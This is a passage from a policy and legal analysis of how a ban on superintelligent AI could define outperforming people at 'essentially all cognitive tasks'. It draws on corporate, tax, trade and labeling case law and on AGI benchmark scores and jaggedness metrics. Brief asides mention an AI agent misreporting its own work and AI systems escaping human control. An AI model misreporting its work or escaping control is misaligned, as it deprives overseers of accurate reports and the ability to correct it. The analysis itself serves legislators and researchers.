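Majumdar first proves that a system can be general under one set of weights and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. No legislator would write a test with one task, but the weights can matter in realistic tests too. Another theorem shows that if the weights could be anything, the highest average score a system is guaranteed would be its score on its weakest task, which is 0.6 for the invented system.

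The paper's theorem is weaker than its claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weights can make a system lose its generality. The proof moves weight onto a task that the system fails, and the amount moved must exceed δ, the share of failures by weight that the test allows. Suppose a law allows failures on 5% of tasks by weight. If the tasks a system fails currently carry no weight, more than 5% of the total weight must move to them before the system fails the test. If they already carry 4%, a shift of just over 1% is enough. An arbitrarily small change is enough if the system is already at the limit or the test allows no failures.

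Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar gap. Under the theorem, a system cannot be robust if some permitted change to the tasks makes its performance noticeably worse on any nonzero share of them. But the last step of the proof works only if the law allows no failures. If a change harms performance on 1% of tasks and the law allows failure on 5%, the system still passes. These two results are therefore a better argument against the all-tasks test than against tests that allow some failures.

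The paper also uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to argue that no program could examine the code of every possible AI system and always decide correctly whether that system was general. This matters little to a regulator, who only has to assess the systems that developers build. The regulator can run a system on a fixed list of tasks, with a time limit for each, and record the scores. Courts don't usually require the certainty that Majumdar shows to be impossible.

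The paper does establish that legislators have to specify the tasks, their weights, the resources allowed and the tolerance for failure, or leave that to someone else. Aguilera Briones adds that definitions based on outperforming people typically don't specify how to combine the results or what counts as success. The word "all" determines how to combine the results, but not which tasks to include.

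Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the list to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving more weight to tasks that people are more likely to care about. Including future interests keeps the list open, so a law would also need a closing date for adding tasks. But much ordinary work consists of tasks that nobody had written down before, so an assessment that excluded everything new might entirely miss the invented system's weakness at learning on the job.

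### Better tools make people harder to beat

Even if the task list never changed, people would get better at the tasks as their tools improved. Suppose the invented system scores 1.2 at AI research relative to the best unaided human, and that same researcher scores 1.25 with help from an older model. Relative to the assisted researcher, the system scores only 0.96, so it falls below the threshold without becoming any less capable.

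If the researcher may use the system under test, the system can hardly ever win, because the researcher can submit its answer and tie. Some people would make the answer worse because they do not always know when to defer to a machine. But the all-tasks test compares the system with the best human result, so one person who copied the answer would prevent a win.

The 2010 cutoff that Genewein and colleagues set for their imagined experts avoids this and is clear enough for a theoretical discussion, but it is difficult to reproduce in court. A tester can take away someone's software but not what they have learned since 2010, and nobody will employ tens of thousands of experts for ten years to provide a baseline. Some tasks also barely existed in 2010, such as checking whether an AI agent has misreported its own work.

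A statute could instead compare the system with people using a fixed list of tools, such as a search engine and ordinary office software, that excludes AI models released after the law took effect. The threshold would then not rise each time a developer released a better assistant. But it would fall further below what people could really do as their tools improved. That seems acceptable in a law meant to limit the power of AI systems, although it would be misleading in a study of whether people still had useful work.

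### A sample exclusion clause

A legislator who wanted to keep the all-tasks test could combine these repairs in a clause like this one:

A test of whether a system outperforms people at every cognitive task should exclude tasks at which the system ties with the best human because no better result is possible. It should also exclude tasks whose value depends on a human performing them, if judges who do not know which output is human do not prefer the human one. Tasks that require a particular person's legal authority or private knowledge should not count either, nor should tasks that people devised after the assessment began.

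The clause excludes tic-tac-toe, championship chess, Maria's vote and tonight's card game from the test. A system could then pass the test in principle, though probably long after it had become superhuman at most tasks. Paragraph (b) needs the blind comparison because, without it, a court might disregard medicine or teaching merely because many people prefer a human doctor or teacher, and the ban would then cover systems that were bad at both.

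A developer can avoid the ban by creating a weakness that none of the four paragraphs covers. For example, it could train its system to translate badly from Faroese into Basque. People have long done such translation, its quality doesn't depend on who does it, and even good translators make mistakes. The best human translator would beat the system, which would then be legal no matter what else it could do. The developer could sell a small translation program separately, so its customers would lose nothing.

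One possible fix comes from S. 2938, which also covers AI that could easily be modified to meet the bill's definition. The clause could disregard any weakness that the developer could remove within 90 days. This would catch the crude trick with Faroese, but the prosecutor would have to prove what a modified system could do. The most convincing way to prove it would be to modify the system, which would mean building what the law forbids.

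Another option is to define superintelligence without a list of tasks. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on a companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it as AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that translated Faroese badly could still meet that definition. Since nobody could safely test for this ability, the draft also limits AI development directly and presumes that anyone who breaks those limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An international agency could propose changes to the technical definitions as the field developed. A national law could use a similar procedure to update its exclusions, although developers would then be less certain about what was legal.

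Yudkowsky and Soares's definition in the book is less strict than the all-tasks test. It sets aside problems with little room for improvement and requires superiority at "almost every" remaining kind of problem, so an AI that translates Faroese badly could still count as a superintelligence. Legislators who copied that wording would close the loophole, but they would have to say how many failures "almost" permits or leave that to the courts.

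## How courts read "substantially all" and similar phrases

Judges and regulators have spent decades deciding how much a phrase such as "substantially all" or "virtually all" can leave out. Their best-known decisions concern company sales, taxes, trade agreements and product labels. None of the rulings described here interprets "essentially all", but one judge came very close.

### Selling most of a company

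Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a stockholder vote before directors sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. The leading case is *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (Quillen, 1974). In December 1973 the board of Signal Companies agreed to sell its oil business for more than $480 million. Signal had started in oil in 1922 but had since bought an aerospace firm and the truck maker Mack. Louis Gimbel, a stockholder, sued to force a vote.

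Quillen, the judge, looked at both quantity and quality. Under his test, directors need a shareholder vote to sell assets that are "quantitatively vital" to the company's operation if the sale is also out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. The oil business made up 26% of Signal's assets, 41% of its net worth and about 15% of its revenue and earnings. Even at the much higher value estimated by Gimbel's expert, it was less than half of Signal's assets. Oil had been Signal's original business, but by 1973 the company routinely bought and sold whole businesses. Quillen concluded that Gimbel's claim to a vote had no reasonable probability of success.

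In a later Delaware case, *Katz v. Bregman*, a business with about half of a company's assets did count as substantially all of them. Plant Industries wanted to sell a Canadian subsidiary that made steel drums. The subsidiary held 51% of Plant's assets and made 45% of its net sales, according to Quimbee's case summary. LexPlug's summary adds that it was Plant's only source of profit. Selling it would have meant giving up Plant's historical business for an untested one in plastic drums.

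The Delaware case *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.* (Strine, 2004) involved a larger share of a company's assets than *Gimbel*. Hollinger International was selling the group that published Britain's *Daily Telegraph* for $1.2 billion, and its controlling stockholder, which held 68% of the votes, wanted the chance to block the sale. The best bids implied that the Telegraph group was worth 56–57% of the company's two main businesses combined. Strine still found that the sale needed no stockholder vote, because the company would keep a profitable group of Chicago newspapers that mattered about as much to it. He reasoned that if the Telegraph group were substantially all of the assets, the Chicago group would be too, and the phrase would mean "approximately half".

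So 51% was enough in one case and 57% was too little in the other because of what each company would have left. Strine observed that whenever earlier courts had found a sale of substantially all assets, there had been great doubt that the remaining business could survive.

Strine also consulted dictionaries and decided that a "fair and succinct equivalent" of "substantially all" would be "essentially everything". The Statement's context note uses almost the same wording. This reading favours a developer, because a system that does worse than people in three out of ten families of tasks doesn't outperform them at essentially everything. Strine then applied Quillen's test rather than deciding the case on the definition alone, and he admitted that the case law offered "less than ideal certainty". Paul, Weiss, a law firm on the winning side, reported that a panel of the Delaware Supreme Court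 declined to halt the sale, which then went through.

The history of the Delaware statute suggests that courts may not read even "all" literally. The law did not mention "substantially all" until 1967. According to commentators whom Strine quoted, lawyers already generally took "all" to mean "substantially all", so that a company could not evade the law by keeping a little property that its business did not need. Legislators added the longer phrase to confirm that reading. A developer might similarly try to evade a ban on superintelligence by deliberately training its system to translate badly from Faroese into Basque. A court that followed the Delaware approach would ignore that weakness, even if the ban covered only systems that outperform people at "all" tasks.

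In this test, quality means only economic importance. The controlling stockholder had argued that the *Telegraph* was far more prestigious than the Chicago papers and that its owner could "have dinner with the Queen". Strine replied that prestige didn't count because the law protects investors. By the same reasoning, a court applying an AI ban should judge the importance of a missing ability by the harm the ban is meant to prevent, not by how much people admire the ability or would be sad to lose their lead in it.

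The test has lasted despite its uncertainty. In 2023 the head of the same court used it to dismiss a claim over a sale by the cybersecurity company Mandiant. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What Constitutes a Sale of “All or Substantially All”* (2023) notes that the statute provides no bright-line test or mathematical formula.

### The tax authorities' percentages

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has put numbers on "substantially all". Some company reorganisations receive special tax treatment only if substantially all of a company's property passes to another company. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 77-37* (1977), a company seeking an advance ruling would meet this requirement by transferring assets worth at least 70% of its gross assets (everything it owns) and at least 90% of its net assets (what remains after subtracting its debts).

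For example, a company with $100 million of property and $40 million of debts has net assets of $60 million. It must transfer at least $70 million, because 70% of its gross assets ($70 million) is more than 90% of its net assets ($54 million). If it owed only $10 million, its net assets would be $90 million and the minimum would rise to $81 million.

The same document applies a different test to nearly the same words elsewhere in the tax code, requiring qualifying assets to make up at least 90% of the gross total, or $90 million for either company. The IRS also stated that its percentages did not set the legal minimum for "substantially all." A company that met them could safely assume it qualified, and one that fell short could still argue in court that it did.

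A court once found that assets worth about 15% of a company's net value were "substantially all" of its assets. *J. E. Smothers and Doris Smothers v. United States* (Wisdom) concerned a Texan couple who owned two companies that rented out industrial uniforms. In 1969 they dissolved the smaller one. It sold its equipment and other non-liquid assets to the larger company for $22,638, and the couple received the remaining $149,000 or so in cash, loans owed to the company and other items. They reported their gain at the low tax rate for a company that was closing down. The IRS said the business was continuing under another name and taxed the money as a dividend, which cost them $71,841 more. It could do so only if the smaller company had transferred substantially all of its assets to the larger one.

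Judge Wisdom, writing for a federal appeals court, agreed with the IRS. The court counted only the assets the business needed to operate, whether or not they appeared on a balance sheet. The uniform rental firm depended on its reputation, its sales staff and Mr Smothers's management, all of which had moved to the larger company. The cash and loans were surplus, so they did not count.

Wisdom also explained how owners could exploit a simple 90% rule. They could stop paying dividends until cash exceeded 10% of the company's assets, then transfer the working business, keep the cash and truthfully say that less than 90% of the assets had moved. AI developers could similarly pad a list of tasks with ones their system does badly. Under Wisdom's approach, a court would strike every task irrelevant to the ban's purpose, but it could do so only if that purpose were clear.

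### Trade agreements and "Made in USA"

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets countries form a customs union if, among other things, they remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them. The WTO case *Turkey* (1999) shows how long such a phrase can stay unsettled. Turkey was forming a union with the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, and had copied their limits on imports of 19 categories of Indian textiles and clothing. India complained, and Turkey argued that without the limits the Communities would have kept Turkish textiles out of the union. Textiles made up 40% of Turkey's exports to the Communities, and Turkey doubted that the rest could be "substantially all the trade".

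The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, noted that member countries had never agreed on what "substantially" meant in this 1940s rule. It said only that the phrase meant less than all the trade but considerably more than some of it. Turkey lost because it did not need the limits to form the union, since it could have used certificates of origin to show the Europeans which textiles were Turkish. The judges therefore never had to decide whether leaving out 40% of one side's exports would have been too much.

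The 40% covers only Turkey's exports to the Europeans, but the rule concerns trade in both directions. If Turkey bought as much from them as it sold to them, and none of what it bought was textiles, the excluded share would be only 20%.

The Appellate Body was firmer about another phrase in the same article, which requires members of a customs union to apply "substantially the same" trade rules to outsiders. A lower panel had thought that comparable rules with similar effects would generally be close enough. The Appellate Body disagreed and required something "closely approximating" sameness, because "substantially" only qualifies "the same". A court could likewise hold that "essentially" only qualifies "all".

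The strictest of these standards comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising. It allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if a product is "all or virtually all" made in the country. In May 1997 the FTC proposed a looser standard, "substantially all", but it withdrew the proposal later that year and kept the older wording in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on U.S. Origin Claims* (FTC, 1997). This suggests that regulators, at least, distinguish between "substantially" and "virtually".

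In 2021 the FTC turned the standard into a formal rule with civil penalties, and several businesses asked for a percentage. One suggestion was to copy California, which allowed foreign parts to make up 5% of a product's wholesale value, or 10% if the parts could not be obtained in the United States. A retailers' association proposed a threshold of 70% American content. The FTC's *Made in USA Labeling Rule* (2021) rejected every fixed percentage because a cheap part can still matter a great deal to buyers, and gave the example of a watch with a foreign movement. FTC staff guidance describes watches made in Nevada from mostly American parts, with inexpensive Swiss movements. A plain "Made in USA" label on them is probably deceptive, because the watches can't tell the time without the movements.

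The guidance also shows when a foreign input is too minor to count. A gold ring made with imported gold can't carry the label, but a clock radio whose plastic case is made from imported petroleum probably can, because the petroleum is an insignificant part of the radio and several steps removed from it.

Businesses also wanted an exemption for materials that nobody produces in the United States, but the FTC refused to give a general one. A maker of vanilla ice cream may be able to use the label despite its foreign vanilla beans, but a seller of ground coffee made from foreign beans probably can't, because the beans are the whole product. By the same reasoning, a court could find that an AI ban covers a system that fails to win at tic-tac-toe, because winning at tic-tac-toe isn't central to superintelligence.

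The FTC can use consumer surveys to judge "Made in America" claims, because its standard depends on what shoppers understand. In a 2013 survey, 57% of Americans agreed that the phrase means that every part of a product, including its natural resources, comes from the United States. The FTC's own 1995 survey found that an unqualified claim would deceive roughly 30% of consumers if only 70% of the cost was American. That is enough to prohibit the claim, since the law forbids claims that mislead a significant minority. An AI regulator couldn't rely on surveys this way, because a survey about "essentially all cognitive tasks" could show what the public imagines but not which missing abilities would make a system safe.

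### Applying these readings to the invented system

Company assets can be measured in money and added up to a known total. Even so, the Telegraph group's share depended on the measure used. It was 57% of the two main businesses by bid price, 49% of the company's revenue and 36% of its assets by book value. Cognitive tasks have no common unit and no known total, so any percentage depends first on who wrote the list of tasks. A court would be wrong to treat 90% of a task list as being as reliable a measure as 90% of a balance sheet.

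But suppose everyone accepts the ten task families as the list. The invented system leads in seven of them, and its later version leads in nine, all but learning on the job. A numerical reading of "essentially all" is then easy to apply, but the result depends on the threshold. At 90% only the later version is a superintelligence, while at 70% both are.

A court reading the phrase qualitatively would judge how much the missing abilities matter, and the earlier rulings suggest different ways to do that. Quillen and Strine considered what the seller would have left, so a court following them would look at what people can still do better. The FTC considers whether a missing part is essential to the product. Under Wisdom's approach, a court would first discard everything irrelevant to the law's purpose. If that purpose is to prevent catastrophe, the relevant families might be the four that could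 form a dangerous capability cluster, and both versions lead in all of them.

| Reading of "essentially all" | Original system, ahead in 7 of 10 | Later version, ahead in 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of families | Outside the ban | Inside |
| At least 70% of families | Inside | Inside |
| Strine: do people keep a substantial lead somewhere? | Outside | Inside, unless learning alone is substantial |
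| FTC: is anything essential missing? | Outside if learning is essential | Outside if learning is essential |
| Wisdom: does it lead in every family relevant to catastrophe? | Inside | Inside |

Learning on the job is the hardest case because it could be as essential to a superintelligence as a movement is to a watch. A developer could argue that a system unable to learn from experience is therefore not a superintelligence. A prosecutor could answer that such a system can still design a pathogen or break into a power grid with the knowledge it already has. The developer is right if the ban is meant to stop machines that can take over any human job, but the prosecutor may be right if it is meant to prevent disasters.

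The qualitative approach can therefore help either side, since judges can use it to ignore an artificial weakness and a developer can use it to turn one real weakness into a complete defence. Legislators could settle much of the argument by stating in the ban which harms they want to prevent. Otherwise, judges would have to infer the ban's purpose, and the word "superintelligence" suggests the broader one.

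### Why criminal law favours the developer

All of these disputes were civil, and the losers faced a cancelled sale, a tax bill, a trade ruling or a fine. But the Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and American courts interpret criminal laws more cautiously.

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and for police and judges to apply it consistently. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law on these grounds. The law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The clause the Court struck down counted as a violent felony any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

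To apply the clause, judges imagined an ordinary instance of the defendant's earlier crime, ignoring what the defendant had actually done. They estimated how risky that ordinary instance was and then decided whether the risk was serious enough. The Court held that uncertainty about both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough made the clause too vague. It also rejected the argument that a law is clear enough as long as some conduct obviously falls under it. So supporters of an AI ban could not save a vague definition just by describing a machine that everyone would call superintelligent.

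A ban on outperforming people at "essentially all cognitive tasks" has a similar pair of uncertainties, since it specifies neither the tasks nor how many of them a system can fail and still be banned. But prosecutors would have a good reply, because the same opinion said that laws may generally apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A finished AI system is likewise an actual thing that experts can test. If the law also listed the tasks, a jury would only have to decide whether the system's results were good enough, and juries already make similar judgments when they decide whether a driver was reckless.

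The reply is much weaker for an unfinished system. If a ban applies during development, a court might have to imagine what a training run would have produced and then decide whether that imaginary system was broad enough to be covered. This is much closer to the problem in *Johnson*. A law against development would be legally safer if it prohibited something a developer can measure at the time, such as training above a fixed amount of computation.

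Even if a law is clear enough to be valid, the *rule of lenity* requires courts to resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. This could decide a case about an uneven system. The later version of the invented system leads in nine families if any margin counts but in only four if "significantly" means a margin of 25%. A court could adopt the second reading out of lenity and acquit the defendant.

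Courts treat lenity as a last resort, for when the text, history and purpose of a law don't settle its meaning. A judge might decide without applying lenity that a deliberately trained weakness at translating Faroese doesn't take a system outside the definition. A criminal court seems much less likely to follow Wisdom and find that 15% is "substantially all". Wisdom was a tax refund case in which the couple had to prove that they were right, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system met the definition.

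Legislators could reduce the problem by using the flexible phrase only for civil orders, such as an order to stop a training run, and a more exact rule for offenses that carry prison terms. Courts tolerate more imprecision in laws with civil penalties than in criminal ones, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). The order to stop would probably matter more than the prison term, since punishing a developer after a catastrophe would not undo it.

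Under the IRS guideline, a company could also find out how the IRS would treat a reorganisation before carrying it out, whereas the FTC does not approve labels in advance. AI developers would need a procedure closer to the IRS's because a large training run is expensive and, if the fears behind the ban are justified, a mistake could be irreversible.

The IRS told companies how much was certainly enough to count as "substantially all", but an AI developer wants to know how much a system can do and still certainly fall outside the ban, so the percentages would have to work the other way round. A regulator might promise not to prosecute over any system that leads in fewer than half of the listed families and shows no dangerous capability cluster. It might also presume that a system leading in 90% is a superintelligence. The invented system, which leads in seven in ten, would fall between these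 thresholds, and its developer would have to ask for a ruling before training the next version.

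## Task lists and test batteries as measures of breadth

A court can't apply a figure such as 90% to cognitive tasks until someone lists the tasks. Governments, psychologists and AI companies have compiled lists that might work, and theorists have proposed a score that doesn't require a list.

### Lists of jobs, abilities and requests

The longest ready-made lists describe paid work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) considers two, O*NET (a US government database with 232 work activities) and ESCO (a European Commission classification with about 14,000 skills). A law that allowed a system to fall short on 5% of the entries would permit about 12 weaknesses under O*NET and 700 under ESCO. It isn't obvious which list would make the law stricter, since one broad activity in O*NET may cover dozens of skills in ESCO.

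If a regulator needed 20 skilled people to establish the human level for each of ESCO's roughly 14,000 skills, it would have to run 280,000 test sessions before testing any AI system. A law that tolerated some failures would require less testing, because a random sample of 400 skills is enough to estimate a 90% success rate to within about three percentage points. Under an all-tasks test, a sample could not show that a system passes, because the system might fail a skill outside the sample.

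Occupational lists omit many cognitive tasks that people do outside work, such as bringing up their own children or plotting a crime. The lists also go out of date, and Morris and colleagues point out that AI itself may change jobs and schooling enough to make them unstable. They add that any shorter selection from the lists may be hard to justify.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory offers a more compact alternative. Psychologists developed it from decades of studies of how people's test scores correlate, and it divides human cognition into roughly ten to twenty broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. A regulator could test each one. But because the categories describe people, they could miss abilities that AI has and people lack, and those are especially important to a ban on superintelligence. Morris and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established that AI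 systems that pass cognitive tests also do well at practical work.

AI companies' records of what users ask for are closer to practical work. Morris and colleagues think such records could be valuable to policymakers but would always lag behind the technology. The records are also likely to make AI look broader than it is, because people stop asking for things it does badly, and those tasks would then be missing from a test based on the records.

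Whichever list a regulator used, a good average in one category could hide failures within it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI errors as local and hard to predict, so that a small change in the wording or format of a question can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects evidence that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones and that extra reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. A legal test would therefore have to specify how much reasoning the system should use, as well as which tasks it should attempt.

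### A score over every computable task

The Legg–Hutter score avoids the problem of choosing tasks by including every task that a computer could simulate. Simpler tasks count for more, according to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), and a task is simple if a short program can describe it.

Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. In their measure, success in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts as much as equal success in 1,024 environments that take 20 bits each.

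These weights would suit a legislator badly. A program that simulated the running of a hotel would be very long, so running a hotel would get almost no weight compared with a tiny puzzle. The weights also depend on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter introduce in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Switching to another machine changes the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists can often ignore that difference, but 20 extra bits would divide a task's weight by about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

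*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a substitute because the original score is unsuitable for testing real systems. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with the method that trains an AI model, not with the finished model. A regulator, however, would test the finished model.

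### Ten domains and the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The psychological approach has produced actual scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The paper adapts Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a system that matches the adult in all of them scores 100%. Its co-authors include Bengio and Tegmark, two leading advocates of a ban on superintelligence.

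| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

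GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday. Neither model earned any of the four retrieval points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements).

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the best models of late 2026 have no official score. Anyone can grade a newer model by following the published task descriptions, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Such disagreement is reasonable in research, but a developer facing prison for breaking a ban would challenge every disputed point.

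The battery also cannot detect superintelligence. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject. A system that scores 100% might be slightly or vastly better than a well-educated adult at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and offer no test for it.

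"A Definition of AGI" also warns that AI systems can use a strength to cover for a weakness, which it calls a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts, and a model with unreliable recall can search the web. The paper argues that these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Rereading is slow and expensive, and it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

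A psychologist has good reason to discount these workarounds, but a regulator should take them into account to the extent that they work. A system that relies on written notes to break into a power grid does the same damage as one that works from memory. This is also a reason to test a model together with its tools. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that today's models can use other software to make up for their weaknesses, and a test without that software would underestimate them.

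### Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their total score could mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by having no long-term memory storage. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects the ordinary average, arguing that general intelligence should require adequate ability in every domain.

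Fourati uses a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean to averages that penalize low scores more heavily. The geometric mean, in the middle of the range, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score sharply reduces the result. Averaging the results over the whole range gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati's ordinary means are 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5 (one point higher for GPT-5 than in the table above).

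The criticism is fair, but the lower numbers depend heavily on the value chosen to represent no measurable ability. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would raise that to about 39%, with no change in GPT-5's ability to remember.

Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because similar percentages on different tests need not mean the same thing.

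### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, whose lead author also led *Levels of AGI*, propose measuring unevenness directly. For each task, they calculate how far the AI is from the human average:

z = (AI score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z of 2 means that the AI's score is above the human average by twice the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. Each z is then capped, for example at 3 and −3, so that one very large lead doesn't dominate the results. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all the tasks. It is zero if a system is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task. With a cap of 3, it can't exceed 3.

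The paper illustrates the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
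| Mathematics z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. That distance was about 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was more capable on these tests, and its performance was more even because it improved much more at the visual puzzles than at mathematics.

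Two tasks are too few to show whether Google's models were becoming more even in general. With a third task at which both models scored −2, the index would have risen from 1.70 to 1.76, making the newer model look slightly more jagged even though it had improved at two tasks and worsened at none.

The models also have more room to improve on some tests than on others. A perfect score gives a z of 2.50 in mathematics but only 1.57 on the visual puzzles, because the human average is 42% of the maximum in mathematics and 64% on the puzzles. A system with perfect scores would therefore appear uneven, with an index of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the top in mathematics, so some narrowing was almost inevitable as it improved. The human comparison groups also differ, since Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics average as that of experts. They present the example only as an illustration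 and leave measuring real models to future research.

Even with hundreds of tasks, the index could not serve as a trigger by itself. A weak system that trailed people by the same margin on every task would score zero, and so would a system that led by at least three standard deviations on every task. Because of the cap, a lead of 30 standard deviations also counts the same as a lead of three.

The index could still be useful alongside a measure of level. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may depend on people to do what it can't, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control. If a model's lowest scores rise while its profile becomes smoother, that may be a sign that it is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

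### How the counting rule changes the verdict

A regulator with a complete profile of a system still needs a rule for reaching a verdict. The table below shows the results of applying five rules to the invented system from the first section. It gives results for the original task families, then with mathematics, the system's best family, split into 51 branches, and then with learning on the job, its worst, split instead. Each branch keeps its family's score, so the system itself stays the same.

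| Rule | Ten families | Mathematics divided into 51 | Learning on the job divided into 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (lowest score) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary mean | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| Share of families won | 70% | 95% | 12% |
| Weighted share (each original family keeps 10%) | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Dividing mathematics into separate subjects gives a list of 60 families. The system wins 57 of them, or 95%, which would satisfy a 90% reading of "essentially all". Dividing learning on the job instead leaves it with seven wins out of 60, too few even for "most". A prosecutor would want the first list and a developer the second. Both could defend their choice, because algebra and geometry are different subjects, and learning a language is different from learning a trade.

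*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* measures generality by the share of task families in which a system reaches a threshold. It requires at least five tasks in each family to make the results more reliable, but this would do little to prevent someone from splitting one subject into many families. Splitting mathematics into 51 families, for example, would require only 255 problems.

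A weighted share solves the problem if the law fixes the weight of each family in advance. The 51 branches of mathematics then share the original 10%, and dividing them further doesn't change that total. But whoever chooses the families still has great influence over the score. Hendrycks and colleagues use three domains for memory, which make up 30% of the total. If they had combined these into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 65% instead of 57%.

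Splitting families into branches doesn't change the floor in the table only because every branch has the same score as its family. In reality, a system would score lower on some branches of mathematics than on others, so a more detailed list would usually lower the floor. The floor can also stay the same despite large progress. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, it was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

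The geometric mean penalizes GPT-5 heavily for that zero, but the invented system's lowest score, 0.6, is not low enough to pull its result below 1.0. A legislator who chose this rule to make weaknesses count would still classify the invented system as better than the best human overall.

A fixed weighted share seems the best of these rules for a breadth test, provided that the regulator publishes the task families and weights before anyone knows how a particular system will score. Publishing them early stops each side from choosing weights to suit its case, though it does not make the weights correct.

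### Whether jaggedness will last

The choice of rule would matter less if AI systems' abilities became even. Toner expects them to stay uneven, partly because some answers are hard to check and some background knowledge is hard to write down. Toner also argues that developers can scale up some abilities almost without limit, while others remain slow to improve. In Toner's view, AI can already build rapport with one person by text, but it may take much longer to match an experienced executive at handling relationships on a video call with several people whose goals conflict. Toner also expects partly physical work to remain a source of unevenness.

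Morris and colleagues agree that jaggedness will probably last, but they also describe the opposing view that it is a passing stage of AI development. In that view, a sufficiently advanced system will direct its own learning until it has no relative weaknesses left. Others, as noted earlier, expect unevenness to disappear once AI can do AI research.

Measurements from late 2026 show that large gaps remain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found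 that progress was still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Models did much worse on tasks that depended on judgment. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

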